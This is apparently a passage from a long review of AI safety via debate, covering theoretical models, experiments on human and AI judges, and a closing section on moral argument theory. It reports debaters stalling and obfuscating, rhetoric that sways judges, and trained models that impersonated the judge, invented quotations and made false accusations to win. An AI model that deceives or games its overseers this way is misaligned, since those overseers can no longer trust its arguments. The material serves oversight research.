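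### A debate made of checkable facts

In Kovařík and Carey's model, a world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question asks for some quantity f that depends on these features and also lies between 0 and 1. Both debaters know every feature, while the judge knows only how likely each possible world is. The debate has three steps:

1. Each debater gives an answer without seeing the other's.
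2. They take turns revealing one feature at a time, until each has revealed N.
3. The judge works out the expected value of f from the revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer to it wins.

The debaters never lie, because the judge can check one feature and would penalise a lie that the opponent pointed out. The judge updates correctly on each feature but ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing it.

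If f depends on at most N features, the true answer wins, since either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. This can fail with N + 1 features. Suppose there are N + 1 switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether an odd number of them are on. The judge's estimate stays at 50% until every switch is known, and either debater can prevent that by talking about something else. Both debaters then do best by answering "one half", which is always wrong by a half because the true answer is either 0 or 1.

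If the judge instead expects almost every switch to be off, each switch revealed to be on moves the judge from near certainty of one answer to near certainty of the opposite, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest swapping the speaking order as a test. If this changes the debaters' scores a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

### More to show than there are turns

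A debate can pass that test and still fail. Suppose a shipment has K = 10 boxes, the judge thinks each is equally likely to be damaged or intact, and the question is whether all ten are intact. They are, but each debater has only N = 7 turns. The honest debater shows seven intact boxes while the opponent describes the colour of the lorry. The judge's final estimate that the whole shipment is intact is

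2^−(K − N) = 2^−3 = 12.5%,

so the debater who answered "no" wins, whoever spoke first. In a variant where the judge gives the true answer no chance at all until the last feature comes out, the error is 1, the largest possible.

The failure is rare with these expectations, because only one such shipment in 1,024 is intact, and in all the others a single turn is enough to show a damaged box. But if the supplier never sends damaged boxes and the judge still expects half the boxes to be damaged, the honest debater loses every time. Kovařík and Carey warn that a biased judge could make these worst cases the norm.

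One side can also need more turns when every argument is independent evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. The strengths of the arguments then add up, if the judge measures each one by the logarithm of how much it changes the odds. Each debater uses the strongest arguments first. Suppose the judge starts undecided, the true answer has 20 small points in its favour, each of strength 0.5, and the false answer has three large ones of strength 2. All the evidence together makes the true answer 98% likely, but the judge's verdict depends on the length of the debate:

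| Turns for each debater | Strength shown for the true answer | Strength shown for the false answer | Judge's final probability for the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 1% |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 20 | 10 | 6 | 98% |

A short debate thus favours whichever answer has its support concentrated in a few strong points. The speaking order makes no difference here either.

Kovařík and Carey also describe a class of questions on which an incomplete debate comes close to the truth. The features of these questions must differ in importance in a known way. For example, the first feature might shift the answer by at most half of its range, the second by at most a quarter, and so on. Even if each turn reveals only one binary digit of one feature, the judge's error is at most a thousandth of the range after each debater has taken 100 turns. The question about the shipment is not in this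 class, because any one box can change the answer completely.

### Stalling with true statements

A debater can also use up the opponent's turns. Suppose the question is whether a bridge is safe, and it is. The dishonest debater reveals that one delivery of steel failed its strength test. The judge had not allowed for something so unusual, and their estimate that the bridge is safe drops to zero. The honest debater must spend a turn revealing that the builders sent that delivery back, which is equally unusual. The estimate returns to where it was, but the honest debater has one turn fewer for the rest of the case. In Kovařík and Carey's terms, the dishonest debater has raised an unlikely problem that needs an equally unlikely fix.

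A question may contain many such pairs, and a single problem may need several fixes. If each problem needs three fixes, a debater with nine turns cannot answer four problems, because together they need twelve fixes.

People often complain that a false claim takes less effort to make than to refute. Kovařík and Carey's stalling debater gets the same advantage without saying anything false, since the steel did fail its test. An outright lie is easy to deal with in their model, because one check exposes it and the liar is penalised. The complaint applies where the penalty is weaker. Suppose a debater makes 20 false claims, and the judge has time to check only one. If the debater loses only that point, the other 19 may still decide the debate. A rule that one proven lie loses the whole debate would remove most of this advantage, but it would also punish honest mistakes.

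Stalling is harder to forbid because honest critics also raise real problems. Kovařík and Carey mention holding a separate debate about whether someone is arguing fairly, but note that this may be harder to judge than the original question.

### Moving the burden of proof

The judge of the shipment could have avoided the mistake. If any box had been damaged, the opponent could have shown it in one turn, so the seven turns spent on the lorry suggest that none was. A judge who draws this inference, as the judge of the holiday debate did about objections to Bali, will conclude that the shipment is intact. The rules can also make this inference unnecessary. The honest debater claims that all ten boxes are intact, and the opponent wins only by producing a damaged one.

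Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, studied debate rules in a small example. Five facts each support one of two outcomes, and a listener wants the outcome that most of them support. Two debaters know all five facts, but the listener has time for only two arguments. Debaters can't lie and can present only facts that support their own side. The aim is to find the rule that leads to the wrong outcome in the fewest of the 32 possible combinations of facts.

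If only one debater speaks and wins by presenting any two favourable facts, the listener is wrong in ten cases. The errors fall to four if the two facts must both come from facts 1, 2 and 3 or both from facts 4 and 5, because a speaker with three favourable facts always has such a pair, while one with only two often does not. The best rule leads to five errors when both debaters speak at once, with one fact each, and to three when one speaks and the other replies.

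The rule with three errors looks odd because facts 1 and 3 do not rebut each other, although all five facts carry equal weight. Only fact 2 successfully answers fact 1, and only fact 4 successfully answers fact 3. The choice of reply is informative because a speaker who answers fact 1 with fact 3 probably could not use fact 2. Ordinary listeners seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how to answer an expert's report that one television channel had the better programmes on Tuesday. The students could cite one of two equally good reports favouring the other channel, one about Wednesday and one about Thursday, and about 69% chose Wednesday.

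But people may not be able to follow the best rules. Glazer and Rubinstein illustrate this with five cities, two of them in the Far East. A rule that the reply must concern a city in the same region as the opening argument is easy to state, but it leads to seven errors. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett, 2025) proposes a general framework for finding good rules for AI debates. In one of its examples, a politician sets up a game between two economists that shows how many supporting examples each had to choose from.

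Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a rule that makes no errors. One debater lists three facts as favourable, and the other wins only by proving that one of them is not, so only one fact needs proof. The rule works because a debater may claim more than they have time to prove. Kovařík and Carey's model does not allow such broader claims, though they consider them critical to the success of debate. Allowing them also deals with stalling, if anyone who raises a problem must also show that its fix is missing.

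These remedies require an opponent who knows which claim is false. In the shipment debate, the honest side knows what to say but lacks the turns to say it, so a longer debate or a different burden of proof is enough. Against an obfuscated argument, the honest side does not know which claim to attack, even if it has plenty of turns. A rule that lets a list of claims stand until someone disproves one would even help the dishonest debater, who could list 1,000 ranges of numbers and challenge the opponent to find the one that contains a factor.

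### What competing persuaders reveal

Competition between parties can reveal the whole truth when they have unlimited time. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise a result that Milgrom and Roberts published in 1986. Suppose the parties can prove what they say and, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known. Then full revelation is the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which no party gains by changing its strategy alone. If the decision maker were about to believe something false, the party who wanted the truth known would prove it. A debate between two opposite answers meets the second condition, because the honest debater always wants the truth known. The shipment debate still fails to reveal the truth, because proving it takes more turns than the honest debater has.

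Gentzkow and Kamenica assume in their model that nobody can drown out other people's information with useless messages. In one of their examples, two competing companies each sell a drug that works for 20% of patients, and each can publish trial results only about its own drug. If both publish, each sells to 34% of consumers, and if neither does, each sells to 25%. But if only one publishes, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, so both stay silent. If each company could also publish results about the other's drug, full revelation would be an equilibrium. Debaters should therefore be free to present evidence about both answers.

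Revealing evidence can also be expensive, for instance when lawyers have to search through documents. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, show that adding a second advocate can then leave the judge worse off, even if the two advocates have opposite interests. An advocate who stays silent to save the expense leaves the judge with a less favourable view than the advocate thinks correct. If someone else will also present evidence, the advocate expects it, on average, to move the judge towards the view the advocate thinks correct. The advocate therefore loses less by staying silent, and reveals less. When hiding evidence costs more than revealing it, for example because of fines, the effect reverses: each advocate reveals more when others do, and an extra advocate always helps. The model assumes that advocates can't lie, that each receives separate evidence,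 and that the judge can't tell whether a silent advocate has any.

All of these results require evidence that a debater cannot fake. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) shows that when debaters can send any message without penalty and the judge can check none of them, a debate between opponents does not change the judge's guaranteed error rate, and the judge does best by ignoring both sides.

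In *Competition in costly talk*, Vaccari (2023) studies the case in between, where two fully informed opponents can lie but lose more by telling bigger lies. In the equilibria that Vaccari considers most plausible, each opponent sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, so the judge learns only part of what they know. When their reports conflict, the judge knows that at least one is false and decides by placing a burden of proof on each side, which depends on that side's bias and on how much it loses by lying. The judge treats the two sides equally, by believing the more extreme report, only if they are alike in these respects and neither starts with an advantage.

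### Judges who err predictably

Most of these models assume that the judge has accurate expectations and reasons soundly. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) dropped this assumption in its 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The post assumes instead that people are wrong about at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. An argument should then succeed only if it would still hold whichever questions people were wrong about, up to that fraction.

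The post proposes a rule to enforce this. The debater attacking a claim may mark certain kinds of question as unreliable and replace the human answers to them with any others, as long as these make up at most a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the debater defending the claim can win exactly when some argument for it is robust to that many errors. It is unclear what happens with less computing power. The rule would limit the bias that Charlie Steiner described in his objection to prover-estimator debate, since an argument that relied on people's readiness to believe cheerful claims would fail once the attacker replaced the biased answers.

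The attacker could not write out a list of every marked question, so the post suggests using a saved copy of the attacker, as in cross-examination, to decide whether to reject each human answer. The judge can test the copy on random questions to check that it doesn't reject too many answers. But the copy would have to work out in advance which answers might matter, and this could be very hard.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what ε is a fraction of. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win could steer almost every debate into that 1%. Measuring errors on the questions that trained debaters put to people would avoid this, but there is less reason to expect people to be reliable on such strange questions. One commenter raised the opposite problem, that any single topic is such a tiny share of all questions that an attacker who knows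 the topic could mark every question relevant to it. The defender would then lose even with a true claim, unless they could prove it without human answers.

The same commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. The reply was that teams of experts could spend much more time on a sample of the questions and compare their answers with ordinary judgments. Developers could also raise ε until the method stopped being useful and then lower it slightly, though this bases ε on convenience rather than safety. Comparison with experts reveals only errors that more time and expertise would correct. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists moral blind spots, limited attention and flawed reasoning among the causes of systematic error. If the experts share a moral blind spot with everyone else, their answers will agree with the ordinary ones, and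 the measured error will be too low.

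## Experiments with debates that have a known answer

When experimenters know the right answer, they can count how often the honest side wins and change one feature of the debate at a time to see what makes it lose. Most experiments from 2022 to 2024 used questions about short stories. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that one or two rounds of argument did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. The following year, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported better results, at least with skilled human debaters. Its judges could not see the story, and they were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that may be wrong. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that weaker AI judges also benefited when stronger models debated. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play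 Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) showed that training debaters against copies of themselves made judges more accurate. These judges also saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. When a Google DeepMind team let judges see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. Some of the early success may therefore have come from debaters quoting text that judges could not otherwise see, with their arguments adding little.

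### Rhetoric in debates about detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a persuasive style can sway judges when the facts stay the same. The Brown University team used four short detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom readers had suspected most. In *The Diamond Necklace*, for example, the culprit's pointed heels left marks in the carpet, and the innocent character was a colonel whose large coat pockets could have hidden the necklace.

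Each debate had six speeches. Each side described the scene using true facts that helped its case, then made its argument, then replied to the other side. The judges had not read the story. To create the manipulated debates, the team had an AI model rewrite one side's argument and reply in one of four styles, none of which relied on emotional appeals.

| Style | What the debater did | Shift toward that side (percentage points) | 95% interval |
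|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to the facts in the opening speeches | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Reasoned badly, for instance by offering a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used legal or technical-sounding terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Wrote more and added a supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The team applied each style to the honest debater in some debates and to the dishonest debater in others, with two versions of each. This produced 64 manipulated debates, and one unmanipulated debate per story brought the total to 68. Each of 369 online participants judged one debate and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit.

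Overall, the manipulations moved judgments 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. No single style had a statistically significant effect, since only 72 to 76 people judged each one, and the results do not show that any style works better than the others. The styles differ in how unfair they are. An honest advocate might well return to the opening facts, and the longer speeches added a reason as well as words.

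The 8.6-point shift is half the difference between how often judges chose the first speaker when that speaker's case was manipulated (66.9%) and when the second speaker's was (49.7%). In the unmanipulated debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker. Manipulation therefore seems to have greatly helped second speakers but not first speakers. However, only 72 people judged unmanipulated debates, so this pattern may be due to chance.

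Liu and colleagues chose the manipulations partly because they worked. Six AI models judged every debate before any person did, and the team kept a manipulated debate only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated the debate again. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and ordinary jargon or length may have less effect. The selection resembles training, though, in which debaters keep the tactics that win.

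The opponent also had no chance to expose the trick, because the team rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged. Nobody pointed out that a choice was false or that a technical term meant nothing. Debate is supposed to protect judges by letting an opponent do this. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to unanswered rhetoric, and a live opponent might have reduced the effect. The team also never manipulated both sides at once, as would happen if training taught every debater the same tricks. Rhetoric that helped both sides equally would make verdicts less informative without favouring the false answer.

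Judges were right only about 51% of the time, with or without manipulation, no better than a coin toss. The questions were hard because the innocent suspects were the ones readers had found most suspicious, but the debates did not make the answers obvious. Even judges who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time. Experience judging debates did not improve accuracy.

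After giving their verdicts, only 30% of judges correctly identified the manipulated side, and only 11% correctly identified the style. Judges reported some bias almost as often in the unmanipulated debates (49%) as in the manipulated ones (55%). Those who correctly identified the manipulated side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. They may have discounted the rhetoric because they spotted it, or, since the question came after the verdict, they may have been more likely to see bias in the side they had just voted against.

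Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges towards such evidence might help. Most of the difference comes from *The Diamond Necklace*, where 29 of the 34 judges who cited physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the other 16. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Directing judges towards physical evidence may therefore work only when the decisive clue is physical.

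### Who speaks first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when the honest debater spoke second. In the unmanipulated debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. The difference between speaking first and second is much larger than the effect of the rhetoric, but speaking order may not be the whole cause. The honest debater spoke first in the same two stories throughout, and those stories may have been easier.

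| Story | Who spoke first | AI judges who were right in the unmanipulated debate | People who were right, among those who explained their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | Honest debater | 3 of 6 | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | Honest debater | 2 of 6 | 66% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Dishonest debater | 5 of 6 | 51% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Dishonest debater | 3 of 6 | 29% |

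Liu and colleagues consider the order effect unconfounded, because the honest debater spoke first in half of the stories and second in the other half. But with only four stories, the two halves could still have differed in difficulty. Some evidence does suggest that speaking order mattered. People favoured the first speaker in three of the four stories, including *The Missing Briefcase*, where the first speaker was wrong. The AI judges did not find the first two stories easier, although AI judges and people may find different stories hard. Running every story in both orders would separate the effect of speaking order from that of difficulty.

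Going second can be an advantage. In the 2018 digit experiment, the honest debater did better when moving second. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also found that taking turns could bias the judge towards the second speaker. For this reason, several of the same researchers later had debaters write simultaneously.

### Whether judges correct a mistaken opinion

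The detective stories were new to the judges, whereas people often have an opinion before they hear a debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied whether debate corrects such opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. One was supersonic aircraft. Someone who believes they never existed will probably also accept a false statement about American policy on them in the 1970s.

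The team recruited 507 people for five versions of the experiment, and roughly half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. In the basic version, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant increase. Another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

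The debate group had more room to improve because it started below 50%. If everyone had guessed again at random, about half would have been right, so luck could account for part of the rise. The final accuracies differ by about nine points, and with roughly 80 or 90 people in each group, chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. The experiment is reasonable evidence that debate can correct opinions, but weaker evidence that it does so better than a single adviser.

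To see whether the correction carried over, the team asked a further group about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% for the statements they had judged beforehand, but the difference was not significant. A majority vote among several people who had read the debate improved accuracy more, from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

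Confident judges were more reliable here than in the detective debates. Of the judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right, compared with 61% of all judges in the same pool. The detective stories had an innocent suspect who looked guilty, so the judges who felt surest may have fallen for the misleading clues. Confidence may therefore be a useful sign of accuracy on ordinary questions but a poor one on questions where a wrong answer is especially attractive, and a dishonest debater would want to argue about those questions.

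AI judges gained much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the answers already, so debate could add little and the dishonest debater could talk them out of correct answers. Results also varied among models that the team instructed to hold mistaken beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% correct to 20.2%, and GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The team told these models to keep their assigned view but to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so a model that kept its false belief may have been following instructions.

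Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss the debates in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong answers 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a panel of different models, even when the copies start with different opinions.

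Carro and colleagues wrote the statements without having experts check them, so the answer key may contain mistakes. The questions were also simple, and people got them wrong because they lacked a fact that a short debate could supply. When people disagree for political reasons, they may have already heard the facts and rejected them.

Rahman and colleagues used subjects of this kind in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They presented factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change to people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs, and to AI judges with personas designed to mirror those beliefs. Debate helped judges assess the claims. The people improved less than those in Carro and colleagues' later study, but the comparison is uneven because Rahman and colleagues' judges started from a higher accuracy. The AI judges with personas did better than both the people and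 the AI judges without personas. The two studies' results for AI judges conflict, perhaps because a persona changes a model's answers less than a direct instruction to believe something false.

People in the 2025 study judged more than one debate, so an earlier debate could influence a later verdict. Carro and colleagues avoided this by giving each person only one debate. A subtler limit is that a contested factual claim still has an answer that scientists can support with evidence. Moving a sceptic towards that answer shows that debate can overcome some resistance to facts, but it doesn't show how debate affects disagreements about values.

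### Debate as a source of training labels

A model trained on a judge's verdicts learns to repeat the wrong answers that the judge approves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports how often AI judges made such mistakes on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, and another copy of that model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The researchers compared this form of debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer alone. They scored the judges by averaging how well they recognised correct answers and how well they recognised wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

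| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems the judge could solve alone | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 59% | 1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 52% | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 29% | 15.7 |

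In the three pairings with large gains, the critic lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. It gave the judge something to check, such as an input that made the proposed program fail. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked answers much less often after reading a critic's response, and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarise. A critic can therefore fail to help a judge by discouraging it from checking answers.

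The researchers concluded that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge verifies the critic's claims. In June 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics problems and described the condition instead as a minimum level of ability in the judge. Both explanations fit the programming results, where the only judge that benefited from debate was also the best programmer of the three. Five pairings are too few to determine which explanation is correct.

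The critic is free to agree, so this setting is closer to a second opinion than to a contest between advocates. That freedom also makes the comparison with consultancy fairer, since nobody has to defend an answer they believe is wrong. A single critique produced almost all of the gain, and further replies between the two sides made no measurable difference. Replies might still matter in training, where a proposer could learn to mislead and would need an opponent who learned to respond.

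Kenton and colleagues did train both sides, and they rewarded the critic more when the judge rejected the solution. Without a critic, the model learned to deceive the judge crudely. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and its accuracy had begun to fall. This did not happen with a critic limited to short replies. Peak accuracy with that critic was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with rewards based on the true answers. The larger benefit was that accuracy stayed near its peak, since developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

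The critics did not become honest. They learned to point out steps that the solution had really skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of the problem. Telling them to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because they were rewarded for winning. When the team weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and falsely accused the other side of misreading the question, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply made the judge more accurate, although the proposer also resorted to capital letters and accusations.

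Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, which it learned to do accurately. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent. Knowing the correct answer was therefore not enough to persuade the judge. The team warns that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective questions, where no objective answer anchors the verdict. Moral dilemmas are questions of this kind.

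### Whether any experiment tests hidden flaws

None of these experiments tests obfuscated arguments directly, and no other published experiment seems to. Guan and Hou came closest by training models on the protocol meant to defeat such arguments. But they did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation, and they kept the debates shallow to save computing power. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better than the original one-billion model. In a sample debate from the three-billion model, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%, and the prover's subclaims had so little to do with the claim they were supposed to support that the prover was in no position to hide an error among them.

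*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues that tested whether judges can recognise a faulty step. Each judge saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. The theoretical protocols assume that the judge decides correctly once the debate reaches the bad step, so finding that step is not enough if judges often fail there.

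Short debates over a fixed text leave little room for an obfuscated argument, which needs more steps than an opponent can search. A debater with three turns of 100 words can make perhaps 15 claims, and an opponent who knows the subject can check them all. In the Brown study, both debaters worked from the same few pages and could not add facts, so a false statement about the colonel's coat would have contradicted a sentence the opponent could quote. If the judge cannot see the text, a dishonest debater can leave out a passage or take it out of context, but the opponent can find that passage by reading the text.

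The fallacies in the Brown study were also easy to locate, since the experimenters had planted them and an opponent could have named each one in a sentence. An obfuscated argument defeats even an opponent who is free to reply, because the flaw is hard to find. Results on rhetoric are therefore weak evidence about obfuscation, and a protocol that corrected for jargon and length could still fail against a hidden flaw.

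Programming leaves more room for obfuscated arguments, because a critic may distrust a long program without being able to find an input on which it fails. The two pairings in which critics did not help may include cases like this. However, the proposers were trying to write correct programs, the researchers did not check whether the critics knew that a bug existed, and a capable model could probably find most bugs in solutions to competition problems.

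Debaters trained to win will probably obfuscate more, because training reinforces whatever succeeds. This can produce obfuscated arguments even if no debater intends to deceive. If opponents learn to expose simple lies, the wrong answers that still win will increasingly be those whose flaws the opponent cannot find. Self-play may add to this effect, because a debater's opponent has the same abilities and may also be unable to find the error. The experiments that trained debaters used short answers or very small models, so such arguments had little chance to appear.

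In training so far, debaters have used simpler tricks, such as long-winded criticism and bluffing. As long as these tricks work, a debater gains little from constructing a 1,000-step argument. The lack of obfuscation in current experiments is therefore only mildly reassuring, since better judges would stop the simpler tricks from working first.

Training can also discourage dishonesty. Kenton and colleagues instructed some proposers to give wrong answers, but over time these models ignored the instruction and solved the problems, apparently because correct solutions were an easier way to win. A debater that can choose its answer has a reason to obfuscate mainly when it cannot find the correct answer or cannot defend it within the rules. Experiments that assign one side a false answer remove this choice, so they can show whether obfuscated arguments can win, but not how often a debater would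 choose to make one.

Guan and Hou propose testing obfuscation once models can break claims down sensibly and estimate probabilities reliably. The tests would use deep arguments with hidden flaws and steps that are much harder to check than to write. Such a test would match the problem Barnes and Christiano described only if the experimenters knew where the flaw was and neither debater did. In half of the debates, the experimenters could then tell the honest debater where the flaw was. If the honest debater won far more often in those debates, the difference would measure how much hiding the flaw had reduced its chance of winning.

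## Surveys, opinion records and experiments on unequal moral positions

Moral questions have no agreed answers to check against, but researchers can measure whether one side has more of the arguments that people accept, and whether that side gains supporters. Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson, Irina Vartanova and Fredrik Jansson, who have worked together at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, link the two in their moral argument theory. They hold that public opinion drifts towards whichever position is easier to defend to everyone, even if people change their minds only occasionally and in both directions.

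### Which arguments reach which people

The theory builds on the work of psychologists who sort moral concerns into a few kinds. Harm, fairness and liberty concern what happens to individuals ("we should not be cruel"), while loyalty, authority and purity concern the group and its order ("we should show respect for authority"). Large questionnaire studies described in Vartanova (2021) have found that liberals attach especially high importance to harm and fairness, while conservatives also give much weight to authority, loyalty and purity. An argument about fairness can therefore persuade almost anyone, but an argument about tradition will mostly persuade conservatives.

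"Liberal" and "conservative" here describe the ends of a scale that places people by which arguments they accept. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, acknowledge that this is a simplification. Liberals treat some things as sacred, and they may find loyalty or purity relevant when they judge someone they dislike.

People can't credibly use every kind of argument for every position. Supporters of same-sex marriage usually appeal to fairness and liberty, while opponents usually appeal to purity and authority. Support for same-sex marriage therefore has an argument advantage, meaning that the kinds of argument most people accept favour it over the opposite view.

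To measure how much moral arguments favor one side of an issue, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022), in *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?*, showed online participants statements such as "By law, prayer should not be allowed in public schools." Participants answered yes or no, ticked the arguments that supported their answer, and then ticked those they expected from someone who disagreed. The score uses four kinds of argument (fairness, liberty, violence and other harm). If a participant thinks that fairness and other harm support "yes" and that liberty supports "no", the advantage of "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The researchers average this over all participants, whichever side they are on.

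Liberals and conservatives produced almost the same scores, with a correlation of 0.92. The scores from the 965 people in the United States and Greece whom Strimling and colleagues surveyed for the 2025 study also agreed closely. So the measure reflects more than which side the participants favour. It measures how many kinds of argument apply to a position, or how clearly they apply, but not how much each kind should count.

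### How unequal switching moves a population

Eriksson and Strimling (2015), in *Group differences in broadness of values may drive dynamics of public opinion*, proposed the original mathematical model. In the version that Strimling and colleagues use, everyone is either liberal or conservative and holds one of two opinions on an issue. Time passes in steps:

1. Each person has a small chance, d, of hearing an argument from someone picked at random, who argues for their own opinion.
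2. A conservative who hears an argument for the other opinion switches with probability s, whichever opinion it is.
3. A liberal switches to the advantaged opinion with probability s, but away from it with the lower probability (1 − a)s, where a is the size of the advantage.

Let l and c be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, q the proportion of liberals in the population, and p the share of the whole population who hold that opinion. In one step, the shares change by

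change in l = ds[(1 − l)p − (1 − a)l(1 − p)]

change in c = dsq(l − c).

The first formula subtracts the number of liberals who leave the advantaged opinion from the number who adopt it. In the second, conservatives move towards the advantaged opinion only while it is more popular among liberals than among conservatives.

Suppose there are 1,000 liberals and 1,000 conservatives, and half of each group holds the advantaged opinion. Everyone hears one argument per step, s is 20% and a is 0.5. Of the 500 liberals who hold the other opinion, 250 hear an argument for the advantaged one, and 50 switch. Of the 500 liberals who hold the advantaged opinion, 250 hear an argument against it, but only 25 switch. Among conservatives, 50 switch each way. After one step, 525 liberals and 500 conservatives hold the advantaged opinion. Conservatives now hear arguments for it slightly more often than arguments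 against it, so in the second step slightly more of them switch to it than away from it.

| Steps | Liberals with the advantaged opinion | Conservatives with the advantaged opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.5% | 50% |
| 2 | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 69% | 57% |
| 20 | 80% | 69% |

Opinion shifts over these 20 steps without anyone discovering a new argument or becoming a better speaker. A smaller advantage slows the process, but even a tiny one eventually wins over the whole population because nothing in the model stops it. The movement comes from liberals, who accept fewer kinds of argument, and without them opinion would stay where it was. In *Trends in public opinion explained by the moral psychology*, Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues attribute the trend to "liberals' refusal to be influenced by certain kinds of arguments", which leaves conservatives constantly catching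 up.

### Trends in the United States

The group's first large test, in 2019, covered 44 years of American polls. Support for gay rights had risen sharply in that time, while opinion on abortion had barely moved, and the researchers wanted one theory to explain both. They found that positions better supported by arguments about harm and fairness were more popular among liberals. These positions also gained support among both liberals and conservatives, and those with a larger advantage in such arguments gained it faster.

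Eriksson and colleagues repeated these comparisons in 2022 with two long-running American surveys. Of 108 advantaged opinions, 90 were more common among liberals than conservatives. Across the 27 issues in one survey, opinions tended to change faster when the advantage was larger (correlation 0.61, 95% interval 0.30 to 0.80).

They also tested a new prediction. If discussion drives the trend, liberals who often talk about politics should hold advantaged opinions more often than liberals who rarely do, while conservatives should show little difference. The surveys covered about 22,000 people, and the researchers controlled for education, age, gender, ethnicity and media use. Liberals who discussed politics one standard deviation more had 13% higher odds of holding the advantaged opinion. For example, if 60% of one group of liberals held an opinion, about 63% of a group that talked about politics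 that much more would hold it. The difference was larger on issues with a larger advantage.

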